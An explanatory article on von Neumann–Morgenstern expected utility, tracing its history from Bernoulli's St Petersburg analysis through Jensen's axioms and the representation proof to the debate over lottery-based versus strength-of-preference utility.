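# Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and what it measures

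## Utility, preference and measurement before 1944

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is a numerical scale for the outcomes of risky choices. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions (the axioms), one can assign every outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. A gamble's expected number is the sum of its outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called these numbers utilities, and economists and philosophers have disagreed ever since about what they measure. Some hold that they only summarize the person's preferences, while others hold that they also measure how strongly she wants each outcome, or how much good it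 does her.

An *outcome* is a way things may turn out, described as fully as the preferences in question require. A *lottery* is a set of outcomes, each with a probability. A raffle ticket is a lottery in this sense, and so is a surgical operation that goes well nine times out of ten. A *preference* is an agent's ranking of outcomes or lotteries. Writers disagree about whether that ranking is a pattern in the agent's choices or a state of the agent's mind.

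### Two older meanings

In plain English "utility" means usefulness. Broome (1991) describes in *Utility* how Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, narrowed the word to one kind of usefulness. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham defined utility as the property by which an object "tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". He remarked that these all came to the same thing for his purposes. His definition also included preventing pain. Utility in this sense is a property of a thing, such as an umbrella or a law, and happiness is its effect on people.

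In the 1870s, William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras, the first "marginalists", explained prices by what one more unit of a good is worth to a buyer. "Utility", which had referred to the cause of the buyer's satisfaction, became the usual name for the satisfaction itself. According to Fishburn's *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988), most economists of the period considered utility a psychological quantity that could be measured in its own right, though they disagreed about how precisely. Their central principle was diminishing marginal utility, by which a hungry man gets far more satisfaction from his first loaf of bread than from his tenth.

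Neither group had much reason to distinguish utility in the ethical sense, what one ought to promote, from utility in theّtheory of choice, what people in fact pursue. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of philosophy lecture notes, points out that Bentham and his successor John Stuart Mill were sympathetic to hedonism on both counts, so for them pleasure could be utility in both senses. Without hedonism, the two senses no longer refer to the same quantity. A soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save his comrades gets what he most wants, but it is hard to describe that as what gives him most pleasure.

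### The St Petersburg game

The idea of averaging satisfaction rather than money is older than Bentham and came out of a puzzle about gambling. The seventeenth-century founders of probability theory had held that a gamble is worth its expected payoff. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, gives an example from the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens: if someone hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other and lets you choose a hand, the chance is worth five shillings to you.

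In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli thought of a game for which this rule gives an absurd answer. He used a die. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, simplified the game in 1728 by using a coin, and the usual modern version doubles Cramer's prizes. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss *n*, the player receives 2^*n* dollars. The probability of that is 1/2^*n*, so the expected payoff is

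½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. If the expected payoff were the right price, a player ought to hand over any sum at all for a single game, and nobody would.

Nicolaus suggested that sensible people treat a very improbable win as if it were impossible. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli argued instead that an extra sum of money is worth less to someone the more they already have. Daniel published his answer in Latin in 1738, in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, and the game is now named after the city.

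*Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954, English translation) begins with a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket that gives him an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The expected payoff is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thinks the man would not be foolish to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. He concludes that the value of a gamble depends on who holds it, and that one should average the benefit each sum of money would bring to that person.

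He then needed a rule for the benefit. His proposal was that a small gain is worth less the more one already has, in exact proportion: if *x* is a person's fortune and d*x* a tiny addition to it, the added benefit is d*y* = *b* d*x*/*x*, where *b* is a constant. Adding up these increments from a starting fortune *a* gives

*y* = *b* log(*x*/*a*).

Under this rule, going from 100 ducats to 200 brings the same benefit as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The value of a gamble is then the sure gain that would bring the same benefit as the gamble's average. The lottery ticket is therefore worth about 1,300 ducats to someone who has 100 and about 9,500 to someone who has 100,000, so the poor man is right to sell it and the rich man is right to buy it.

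The logarithm also gives the St Petersburg game a finite value. For a player who starts with nothing, the average of the logarithms of the prizes is log 4, so the game is worth four dollars. Bernoulli's own prizes were half as large (one ducat, two, four and so on), so he calculated a value of two ducats. This value rises slowly with wealth, to about three ducats for a player who has ten, four for one who has a hundred and six for one who has a thousand.

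Bernoulli also applied his theory to ordinary gambling and insurance. Suppose two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on an even chance. The game is fair in money, but it leaves each player worse off, because an even chance of ending with 50 or 150 ducats is worth less to him than 87 for certain. Insurance can benefit both sides, even when the premium exceeds the expected loss. In Bernoulli's example, a merchant expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles by sea, on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. An insurer asks 800 rubles, while the expected loss is 500. Bernoulli calculates that the merchant should still buy the policy if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles, and that anyone with more than about 14,243 rubles gains by selling it to him.

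Bernoulli's case for the logarithm is not very strong. He calls inverse proportion "highly probable", supports it with one argument about people whose fortunes and incomes differ by the same factor, and admits exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom. The logarithm also doesn't fully resolve the puzzle, because if the prizes grow fast enough, the average of their logarithms is infinite too. But most of the theory works with any curve that flattens as wealth rises, since any such curve means that the players lose by the fair bet and the merchant has a reason to insure.

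Cramer had in fact used a different curve ten years before Bernoulli's paper came out. In a letter of 1728 to Nicolaus, which Daniel printed at the end of his own paper, Cramer supposed that the satisfaction from a sum of money grows as its square root. With prizes of 2^*n* dollars the average satisfaction is

√2/2 + √4/4 + √8/8 + … = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41,

and the sum of money whose square root is 2.41 is about $5.83, or, as Fishburn puts it, a little under six dollars. (Cramer's own answer was 2.9 ducats, again because his prizes were half the size.) Cramer ignored what the player already owned.

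Fishburn separates two claims in Bernoulli's paper. The first, which doesn't involve risk, is that wealth has a subjective value to its owner, and that this value rises more and more slowly as wealth grows. The second is that people should judge a gamble by the average of these values. Bernoulli therefore took subjective value to exist before anyone gambles, and someone could accept that and still reject the averaging.

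Bernoulli's word for the quantity was *emolumentum*. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, says that "utility" is a bad translation and that "good", "benefit" or "wellbeing" would be better. The translator, Louise Sommer, however, gives "mean utility" in a footnote as the literal meaning of Bernoulli's *emolumentum medium*. She also uses the word in translating Cramer's French, where she has people with common sense value money by the "utility" they can obtain from it. In Moscati's translation, people of good sense value money by the use they can make of it. Economists who read Sommer's 1954 translation therefore saw "utility" used for benefit in an eighteenth-century paper, ten years after von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the word for something else.

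### From quantity to ranking

Moscati reports that most economists accepted Bernoulli's theory, with some reservations, from the 1870s to the 1910s. It fit their existing belief that satisfaction is measurable and grows more slowly as wealth rises. A change in the theory of consumer choice without risk then undermined it.

Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist writing around 1900, doubted that anyone could measure pleasure, and he saw that the theory of demand did not need the measurement. A shopper with a fixed budget buys the affordable basket of goods she ranks highest, so an economist needs only her ranking to predict what she buys. How much she prefers the best basket to the second best does not affect the prediction, and no purchase could reveal it. In 1934 the British economists John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt the theory of demand on this basis. They replaced the marginalists' question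 of how much satisfaction one more loaf brings with the question of how much of another good the shopper would give up for it, which depends only on her ranking.

One can still attach numbers to a ranking. A function *represents* an agent's preferences when it gives the higher number to whichever option the agent prefers. If only the ranking matters, many functions represent it equally well. Suppose a woman prefers a week by the sea to a day trip, and a day trip to a weekend at home. The numbers 100, 40 and 0 represent her preferences, but so do 100, 60 and 0, or 3, 2 and 1. A scale on which only the order of the numbers has meaning is *ordinal*, and the economists who wanted utility to be only ordinal are known as ordinalists.

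Diminishing marginal utility has no meaning on such a scale. As a sum of money grows, its square root rises ever more slowly and its square ever faster, but both represent the preferences of someone who simply wants more money. Expected utility has no meaning on it either. The two sets of numbers rank the woman's three outcomes identically, but they imply opposite choices if she is offered a coin toss between the week by the sea and the weekend at home. The toss has an expected value of 50 under both sets, which is more than the day trip's 40 under the first but less than its 60 under the second.

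So Bernoulli's averaging needs a scale that carries more information than an ordinal one. Temperature is the standard example. Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. This is a *positive affine transformation*, which replaces each number *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is greater than zero, and so changes only the size of the unit and the position of the zero. It preserves ratios of differences. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and the same is true of the corresponding Fahrenheit steps, from 68 to 104 and from 50 to 68. It does not preserve ratios of the temperatures themselves, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. A scale is *cardinal* when it is fixed up to a positive affine transformation, so that ratios of differences are meaningful but the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

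Expected utility allows exactly this freedom. Converted to "Fahrenheit", the woman's first set of numbers becomes 212, 104 and 32. The coin toss now has an expected value of 122, which still beats the day trip at 104. The ranking of all other lotteries is also unchanged, because averaging and then converting gives the same result as converting and then averaging. Fishburn also proves the converse: if two functions rank all lotteries over the outcomes in the same way by expected value, one must be a positive affine transformation of the other. On the woman's first set of numbers, for example, the day trip ties with a lottery that gives a 40% chance of the week by the sea and otherwise the weekend at home. A second function that ranks all lotteries in the same way must preserve this tie, so if it assigns 212 to the week and 32 to the weekend, it must assign 104 to the day trip, which is 40%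 of the way from 32 to 212.

The usual history of economics has a cardinal period from about 1870 to 1910 and an ordinal one after it. *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, from Bocconi University, describes Moscati's challenge to this history. On the older view of measurement, measuring something meant finding its ratio to a unit, as one does with length. This requires more than a cardinal scale, on which such ratios are meaningless. In *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, Moscati traces cardinal utility in the present sense to a debate about whether people can rank changes from one combination of goods to another. Pareto began the debate, and it continued until 1944. In the 1920s and 1930s, a few economists tried to build a cardinal scale from such comparisons without using lotteries, but most of the profession was content with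 rankings.

Economists who kept only the ranking of preferences had no amounts of utility to average, which was nearly fatal to Bernoulli's theory. Another complaint was that the theory could not explain why many people gamble, since a person who maximizes expected utility never takes a fair bet if marginal utility always diminishes. Bernoulli had drawn this conclusion about fair bets himself, and called it nature's warning to avoid dice. Broome attributes the theory's bad reputation to the unattractive implication, in Bernoulli's version, that a person should be neutral about risk to her own good. Broome's explanation is compatible with Moscati's, since Broome's applies to economists who still thought of utility as an amount of good and Moscati's to those who had stopped. According to Moscati, few economists still supported expected utility by the early 1940s.

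## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and how utility is constructed

Bernoulli began with the value of money to its owner and used it to rank gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead started from an agent's ranking of lotteries, which even an ordinalist could accept, and derived utilities from it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own statement of the axioms is terse and hard to follow, and later writers rephrased it. The economist Niels Erik Jensen published the version below in 1967. Fishburn and Wakker call it the most popular version in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, and Fishburn uses it in his own proof.

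Here *p*, *q* and *r* are lotteries, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery too. The expression *p* ≻ *q* means that the agent prefers *p* to *q*, and *p* ~ *q* means that she is indifferent between them. The mixture λ*p* + (1 − λ)*q* is a lottery that gives her *p* with probability λ and *q* with probability 1 − λ. For example, if *p* is a sure win of $10 and *q* is an even chance of $10 or nothing, then ½*p* + ½*q* is a 75% chance of $10.

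### Jensen's axioms

The axioms apply to all lotteries *p*, *q* and *r* and to every λ strictly between 0 and 1.

- *Order*: if *p* ≻ *q*, then not *q* ≻ *p*; and if *p* ≻ *r*, then *p* ≻ *q* or *q* ≻ *r*.
- *Independence*: if *p* ≻ *q*, then λ*p* + (1 − λ)*r* ≻ λ*q* + (1 − λ)*r*.
- *Continuity*: if *p* ≻ *q* and *q* ≻ *r*, then there are probabilities α and β, strictly between 0 and 1, for which α*p* + (1 − α)*r* ≻ *q* and *q* ≻ β*p* + (1 − β)*r*.

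Many textbooks replace Jensen's order axiom with two axioms, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she prefers *p* to *q* and *q* to *r*, she prefers *p* to *r*.

Transitivity follows from the order axiom. Suppose *p* ≻ *q* and *q* ≻ *r*. Applying the second half of the axiom to *p* ≻ *q*, with *r* as the lottery in the middle, gives *p* ≻ *r* or *r* ≻ *q*. The second is impossible because *q* ≻ *r*, so *p* ≻ *r*.

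Completeness is harder to see, because Jensen counts an agent as indifferent whenever she prefers neither lottery, which seems to make completeness trivial. The restriction comes from the second half of the order axiom, called negative transitivity. Suppose a graduate can't decide between a career in law and a career in music, and would remain undecided if the law firm added $1,000 to its offer. She prefers the improved law offer to the original one. By negative transitivity, she must then prefer the improved offer to music, or prefer music to the original offer. She does neither, so she violates the axiom. An agent who satisfies it can be indifferent between law and music, but then any improvement to one of them, however small, must make her prefer it to the other.

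Economists have treated order as part of rationality at least since Bernoulli and Cramer. Fishburn reports the usual defence, which is that a reasonable person who learned that her preferences were intransitive would regard this as an error and gladly correct it. (Others add that someone whose preferences run in a circle may pay for a series of trades that brings her back to where she began.)

The standard argument for independence treats a mixture as a lottery in two stages. Suppose a bag holds one red ball and three white ones, and you must choose between two tickets before drawing a ball. If you draw a white ball, both tickets give you *r*. If you draw the red ball, one ticket gives you *p* and the other *q*. The choice of ticket makes no difference when the ball is white, so it should depend only on whether you prefer *p* to *q*.

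Von Neumann and Morgenstern pointed out that the alternatives in a lottery are mutually exclusive. You never get both *r* and *p*, so *r* can't change the value of *p* in the way that having a right shoe makes a left shoe more valuable. This argument persuaded the economist Paul Samuelson, who had resisted the axiom until 1950. In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), he attributed his change of mind to "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'".

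The two-stage argument also relies on the formal theory's definition of a lottery as a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Under that definition, drawing a ball and then playing *p* is the same lottery as a single draw with the same overall probabilities. Someone who dreads the wait between the stages would treat them as different. Maurice Allais presented the best-known objection to independence at a conference in Paris in 1952, and it doesn't depend on a wait.

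Continuity has a weaker claim to be a principle of rationality. Fishburn calls it more a concession to the real number system than an intuitive requirement. It rules out preferring one lottery infinitely to another. Suppose someone prefers $100 to $1 and $1 to death, but would not exchange a sure dollar for any lottery that offers $100 with even the slightest risk of death. No probability α satisfies the axiom for her. A single number per lottery can't represent her preferences, but a pair of numbers could, one for the chance of survival and one for money as a tie-breaker. Fishburn explains in *Subjective Expected Utility* that continuity ensures that utilities are real numbers rather than such lists of numbers. The axiom also has some common sense behind it, since most people would accept the slight risk of death in crossing a road to collect $100.

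The continuity axiom must use strict preferences. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), which formalizes the theorem in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs by computer, uses a version that allows *q* to be exactly as good as *p*, or even to be *p* itself. In that case, the axiom requires some mixture of *p* with the worse lottery *r* to be better than *p*, but independence implies that *p* is better than every such mixture. Li's axioms, as printed, are therefore consistent only for an agent who is indifferent among all lotteries, so the computer-checked proofs don't verify the theorem for any other agent.

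All the axioms assume that the agent ranks every lottery that can be formed from the outcomes, including lotteries that nobody could ever offer her. Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, say this assumption is "heroic" in some cases.

### From preferences to numbers

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. In Li's example, A is a holiday in Paris, B a holiday in Rome and C a holiday in a remote village. We set *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(C) = 0. These numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 of the Celsius scale. To find *u*(B), we offer the agent a choice between B for sure and a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise, and we vary *p*. Suppose she takes the lottery when *p* is 0.95, takes B when *p* is 0.2, and is indifferent when *p* is 0.7. Then *u*(B) = 0.7.

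These numbers determine her other preferences. If she is offered a choice between B for sure and a 65% chance of A, otherwise C, she prefers B, because the lottery's expected utility is 0.65 and B's utility is 0.7. A lottery that gives A with probability 20%, B with probability 50% and C with probability 30% has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. She may never have considered this lottery, but the axioms determine its place in her ranking. B is exactly as good to her as a 70% chance of A, otherwise C, so she can replace B with that chance. This leaves her with a 20% + 50% × 70% = 55% chance of A, otherwise C, which is worse than the 65% chance in the first lottery.

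The theorem is that this always works. An agent's preferences satisfy Jensen's axioms if and only if there is a function *u* on lotteries with two properties:

*p* ≻ *q* exactly when *u*(*p*) > *u*(*q*), and

*u*(λ*p* + (1 − λ)*q*) = λ*u*(*p*) + (1 − λ)*u*(*q*).

Moreover, any other function with both properties is a positive affine transformation of *u*.

The second property is linearity, and expected utility follows from it. Let *u*(*x*) be the utility of getting outcome *x* for certain. Splitting off the outcomes of a lottery one at a time, and applying linearity each time, gives

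*u*(*p*) = Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of *x*. The averaging that Bernoulli had to assume therefore follows from axioms that don't mention it.

The derivation works for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, so it doesn't cover the St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many. Fishburn extends the formula to such lotteries with a dominance axiom: if a lottery is certain to give you something worse than *x*, it is not better than *x*, and if it is certain to give you something better than *x*, it is not worse.

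### The proof

If such a function exists, the axioms are easy to prove. Numbers have an order. If one number is bigger than another, its average with a third number is also bigger than the other's average with that number in the same proportion. An average of a high and a low number comes as close to the high one as you like if you give the high one enough weight.

The hard part is to get from the axioms to the function. Fishburn's proof begins with two lotteries *b* and *w* such that the agent prefers *b*, the better, to *w*, the worse. (If there are no such lotteries, she is indifferent among all of them and any constant function will do.)

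He first shows that a larger chance of *b* is always better than a smaller one when the alternative is *w*. For example, an 80% chance of *b* is better than a 50% chance. By independence, *b* for sure is better than the 50% lottery, which replaces half of *b* with *w*. The 80% lottery is a mixture that gives *b* for sure with probability 60% and the 50% lottery with probability 40%, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The 50% lottery can also be written as a mixture that gives the 50% lottery with probability 60% and again with probability 40%. The two mixtures differ only in their 60% part, where one has *b* and the other has the 50% lottery, so by independence the 80% lottery is better. The same argument works for any two chances λ > μ, with (λ − μ)/(1 − μ) in place of 60%.

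Let *r* be any lottery worse than *b* and better than *w*. A mixture of *b* and *w* is worse than *r* when the chance of *b* is 0 and better than *r* when it is 1, and raising that chance never makes the mixture worse. There is therefore a threshold λ such that the mixture is better than *r* when the chance of *b* is above λ and worse when it is below λ.

The agent is indifferent between *r* and the mixture at the threshold, which gives a λ chance of *b* and otherwise gives *w*. If this mixture were better than *r*, then by continuity one could mix in a little more of *w* and still have something better than *r*. But the new mixture would give less than a λ chance of *b*, so it must be worse than *r*. By the same reasoning, with *b* in place of *w*, the mixture at the threshold can't be worse than *r* either. No other probability makes the agent indifferent, and Fishburn takes λ as the utility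 of *r*, with *u*(*b*) = 1 and *u*(*w*) = 0. Since larger chances of *b* are better, lotteries with higher utility are better too.

Linearity requires that equally good lotteries can be substituted for each other in a mixture: if *p* ~ *q*, then λ*p* + (1 − λ)*r* ~ λ*q* + (1 − λ)*r*. This needs a proof because Jensen's independence axiom covers only strict preference. Suppose *r* is worse than *p*, and replacing *p* with *q* improved the mixture. Then mixing just enough *r* into *q* would give a lottery *q*′ that could replace *p* without making the mixture better or worse. But *p* is strictly better than *q*′, so by independence this replacement must make the mixture worse, which is a contradiction. The other cases need similar arguments.

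Suppose now that *r* and *s* lie between *w* and *b* and have utilities 0.7 and 0.4. To find the utility of an even chance of *r* or *s*, we can replace *r* with a 70% chance of *b* and *s* with a 40% chance of *b*, otherwise *w* in each case. The agent is indifferent to both replacements, and the result is a 55% chance of *b*, otherwise *w*. So the utility is 0.55, the average of 0.7 and 0.4. In general, λ*r* + (1 − λ)*s* is exactly as good as a chance λ*u*(*r*) + (1 − λ)*u*(*s*) of *b*, otherwise *w*, so *u* is linear.

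So far the scale runs only from *w* to *b*. If there are finitely many outcomes, one can choose the best as *b* and the worst as *w*, and no lottery lies outside the scale. With infinitely many outcomes there may be no best or worst, and the scale has to extend in both directions. Suppose *r* is better than *b*. Then *b* lies between *w* and *r*, so the agent is indifferent between *b* and a lottery that gives *r* with some probability γ and *w* otherwise. By linearity 1 = γ*u*(*r*), so *u*(*r*) = 1/γ. If *b* is as good as an even chance of *r* or *w*, the utility of *r* is 2. If *r* is worse than *w*, then *w* is as good as a lottery that gives *b* with some probability α and *r* otherwise, and *u*(*r*) = −α/(1 − α), a negative number.

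Any wider interval that includes *b* and *w* gives the same values, as long as *u*(*b*) = 1 and *u*(*w*) = 0. For any two lotteries, some such interval contains both. The function therefore ranks all lotteries correctly and is linear throughout.

Uniqueness follows from ties, as with the day trip earlier. If *u*′ is another function with the two properties, then *u*′(*r*) must lie a fraction *u*(*r*) of the way from *u*′(*w*) to *u*′(*b*), so

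*u*′(*r*) = [*u*′(*b*) − *u*′(*w*)] *u*(*r*) + *u*′(*w*).

This is a positive affine transformation, since *u*′(*b*) is greater than *u*′(*w*). Lotteries outside the interval satisfy the same equation.

The holidays illustrate the difference between transformations that respect the agent's preferences and those that don't:

| | A | B | C | B for sure | 65% chance of A, otherwise C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
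| *u* | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 10*u* + 5 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 12 | 11.5 |
| *u*² | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

If we replace *u* with 10*u* + 5, B for sure still beats the lottery. Squaring *u* keeps the order of the three holidays but reverses the choice between B and the lottery.

### Why the book of 1944 has no independence axiom

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* does not state independence, even in its third edition of 1953. This caused great confusion, because anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies independence, so the axioms must imply it somehow.

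Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied their axioms to what they called "utilities" rather than directly to lotteries. These utilities were not yet numbers. Fishburn and Wakker explain that they correspond to indifference classes, each containing a lottery and all the lotteries that are exactly as good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that one can combine imagined events with probabilities, and that "the same must be assumed for the utilities attached to them".

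That step contains the missing axiom. If *p* ~ *p*′, both lotteries belong to the same class. Mixing this class with the class of *r* makes sense only if the result doesn't depend on whether one picks *p* or *p*′. So λ*p* + (1 − λ)*r* must be exactly as good as λ*p*′ + (1 − λ)*r*, which is independence for indifferent lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed this when they wrote down mixtures of classes.

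Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared their procedure with the measurement of mass. Adding masses makes sense only because you can replace an object with another of equal mass without changing the total. Physicists have established this by experiment. Fishburn and Wakker point out that the corresponding claim about preferences has no such support, and people often violate it.

The French economist Edmond Malinvaud was the first to explain this in print, in a short *Econometrica* note in 1952. Norman Dalkey had seen it in 1949, but few people noticed his paper. Jacob Marschak and John Nash each stated independence as an explicit condition in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, without saying where it came from. Even the statistician Leonard Savage, later one of the axiom's chief defenders, had claimed with Milton Friedman in 1948 that weaker conditions were enough, until Samuelson convinced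 him otherwise. Several later writers wrongly credited Samuelson with inventing the axiom. Fishburn and Wakker find no mathematical mistake in the original book, but they call its choice of starting point unfortunate because people compare lotteries, not indifference classes.

After independence had been stated explicitly, mathematicians found that they could assume much less of it. In 1953 I. N. Herstein and John Milnor kept the order axiom but assumed independence only for indifferent lotteries and even chances: if *p* ~ *q*, then ½*p* + ½*r* ~ ½*q* + ½*r*. Repeating the step gives quarters, eighths and so on, and a stronger continuity axiom extends the result to all other proportions. It states that if a series of mixtures of *p* and *r* are all at least as good as *q*, and their proportions approach a limit, then the mixture at the limit is also at least as good as *q*. The same holds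 for "at most as good". Fishburn reports that the two sets of axioms are equivalent, though this is far from obvious.

### What the theorem establishes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function exists, and that it is unique up to the choice of zero and unit among functions that represent preferences by their expected value. Squaring the utilities of the three holidays before averaging reversed the agent's choice, but squaring after averaging preserves it, since B for sure gets 0.49 and the lottery gets 0.65², or about 0.42. The square of expected utility represents all her preferences here as well as expected utility does, but the uniqueness result doesn't apply to it because it isn't the expected value of anything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, writing that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations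 is legitimate".

The axioms and the proof don't describe what goes on inside the agent. In the formal theory ≻ is an undefined relation, and Fishburn says only that it is natural to interpret it as preference. If one person calculates expected utilities before every decision and another goes by habit, but they rank all lotteries the same way, they have the same utility function. Rome's utility of 0.7 means that the agent is indifferent between Rome and a lottery with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village. The theorem holds whether she is indifferent because she wants Rome 70% as much as Paris, measured from the village, or because she wants it less than that but dislikes taking risks.

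## Lottery-based utility and strength of preference: Fishburn and the debate of the 1950s

An agent can be asked directly, without lotteries, how strongly she prefers Paris to Rome. She might be asked whether the step from Rome up to Paris is larger for her than the step from the village up to Rome. In the 1920s and 1930s the economists Ragnar Frisch and Oskar Lange and the mathematician Franz Alt each wrote down axioms for answers to such questions. These answers also yield a numerical scale, which Fishburn distinguishes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's in his 1988 book. He writes *v* for the scale that comes from comparing strengths of preference and *u* for the scale that comes from ranking lotteries. In the 1950s economists argued about whether *u* and *v* are the same.

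### Measuring strength of preference without lotteries

Fishburn's example uses sums of money between $0 and $100. You prefer $100 to $0, so we can set *v*($0) = 0 and *v*($100) = 1. We then look for a sum *x* such that you prefer $100 to *x* exactly as strongly as you prefer *x* to $0. If you settle on $40, then *v*($40) = 0.5. Next you find the sum halfway in strength of preference between $0 and $40, which gets 0.25, and the one halfway between $40 and $100, which gets 0.75. With enough of these midpoints, you can approximate the whole curve closely.

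The general theory starts from comparisons that involve four outcomes at a time. Fishburn writes (*x*, *y*) ≻* (*z*, *w*) when the agent's preference for *x* over *y* is stronger than her preference for *z* over *w*. If her comparisons satisfy the axioms, there is a function *v* such that

(*x*, *y*) ≻* (*z*, *w*) exactly when *v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*) > *v*(*z*) − *v*(*w*).

Such a function can exist only if her comparisons are consistent with one another. For instance, if the step from C up to B is larger than the step from F up to E, and the step from B up to A is larger than the step from E up to D, then the step from C up to A must be larger than the step from F up to D.

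With a rich enough set of outcomes, such as all sums from $0 to $100, *v* is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so it is cardinal. With only a few outcomes, *v* usually isn't unique in this way. Suppose the only outcomes are tea, coffee and milk, and someone likes them in that order but prefers coffee to milk more strongly than she prefers tea to coffee. If tea gets 1 and milk gets 0, coffee can get any number between 0.5 and 1. Fishburn mentions that a finite set of outcomes causes this problem unless the outcomes are evenly spaced or belong to a richer set. Lotteries avoid the problem because they fix a single number for coffee, as they did for Rome.

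Axioms for *v* gave Bernoulli's theory a firmer foundation, since he had assumed that wealth has a measurable value to its owner. Fishburn calls a theory "Bernoullian" if it begins with a function *v* of this kind and then ranks lotteries by expected *v*. Some Bernoullians state the last step as a recommendation to choose the lottery with the highest expected *v*.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern use the same formula, but Fishburn regards their theory as radically different, because they derive *u* from the ranking of lotteries and their axioms don't mention strength of preference.

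The two functions are easy to confuse because both are cardinal and both give the higher number to whichever outcome the agent prefers. They differ in how they define the sum halfway between $0 and $100. For *v*, it is the sum that she prefers to $0 as strongly as she prefers $100 to it. For *u*, it is the sum that she finds exactly as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Neither set of axioms requires the two sums to be the same.

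### A person with two different midpoints

Suppose the person who put $40 halfway in strength of preference is indifferent between $30 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Then *v*($40) = 0.5, but *u*($30) = 0.5. To fill in the rest of each curve, we can assume that it is a power of the sum of money. The exponent for *v* must satisfy 0.4^*k* = 0.5, which makes it log 0.5 / log 0.4, or about 0.756. For *u* it is log 0.5 / log 0.3, or about 0.576. So

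*v*(*x*) = (*x*/100)^0.756 and *u*(*x*) = (*x*/100)^0.576.

Dividing one exponent by the other gives 0.76, so *u* = *v*^0.76.

| | $0 | $30 | $35 | $40 | $100 | Even chance of $100 or $0 (expected value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| *u* | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.50 |

She now chooses between $35 for sure and the lottery. The lottery has the higher expected *v* (0.50 against 0.45), but the $35 has the higher expected *u* (0.55 against 0.50). The same is true of every sure sum between $30 and $40.

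She will take the $35, because she already finds $30 as good as the lottery. Expected *u* must rank her options correctly, since we built *u* from her ranking of lotteries, but expected *v* ranks them wrongly. However, *v* represents her strength of preference correctly and *u* does not, because *u* puts $35 more than halfway up from $0 to $100, while she thinks it is less than halfway.

*u* is not a positive affine transformation of *v*. Both scales assign 0 to $0 and 1 to $100, so any affine transformation from one to the other would have to be the identity, but the scales differ at $30.

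A Bernoullian who thinks rationality requires maximizing expected *v* has to say that this person makes a mistake when she takes the $35. By her own account, getting $35 is less than half as good as getting $100, and the lottery gives her an even chance of $100. She could answer that the lottery would leave her with nothing half the time, and that she minds this more than expected *v* reflects. She doesn't violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, since she maximizes the expected value of *u*.

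### What von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* contributed partly to the confusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compare economics to the early theory of heat, when people could feel that one body was warmer than another but could not say by how much. They then suggest that lotteries can make preference measurable, as the thermometer did for warmth.

Their example is a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To find out which preference is larger, they offer him a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass that has an even chance of containing tea or milk. If he takes the coffee, they consider it plausible to estimate that his preference for coffee over milk exceeds his preference for tea over coffee. They then extend the method to all other probabilities. If he finds coffee exactly as good as a lottery that gives tea with probability α and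 milk otherwise, they propose α as an estimate of the ratio of his preference for coffee over milk to his preference for tea over milk.

This sounds like a method for measuring *v*, but if it is, it doesn't always work. The person in the table prefers $35 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The test with the drinks implies that she prefers $35 to $0 more strongly than she prefers $100 to $35, but she says her preference for $100 over $35 is the stronger one.

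But von Neumann and Morgenstern add in a footnote that they haven't assumed any direct intuition of the relative sizes of two preferences. They assume only that a person can tell which of two things he prefers, because one can reliably establish that by asking him. On this reading, "his preference for coffee over milk exceeds his preference for tea over coffee" means only that he would choose coffee over an even chance of tea or milk, so offering him that choice can't give a wrong result.

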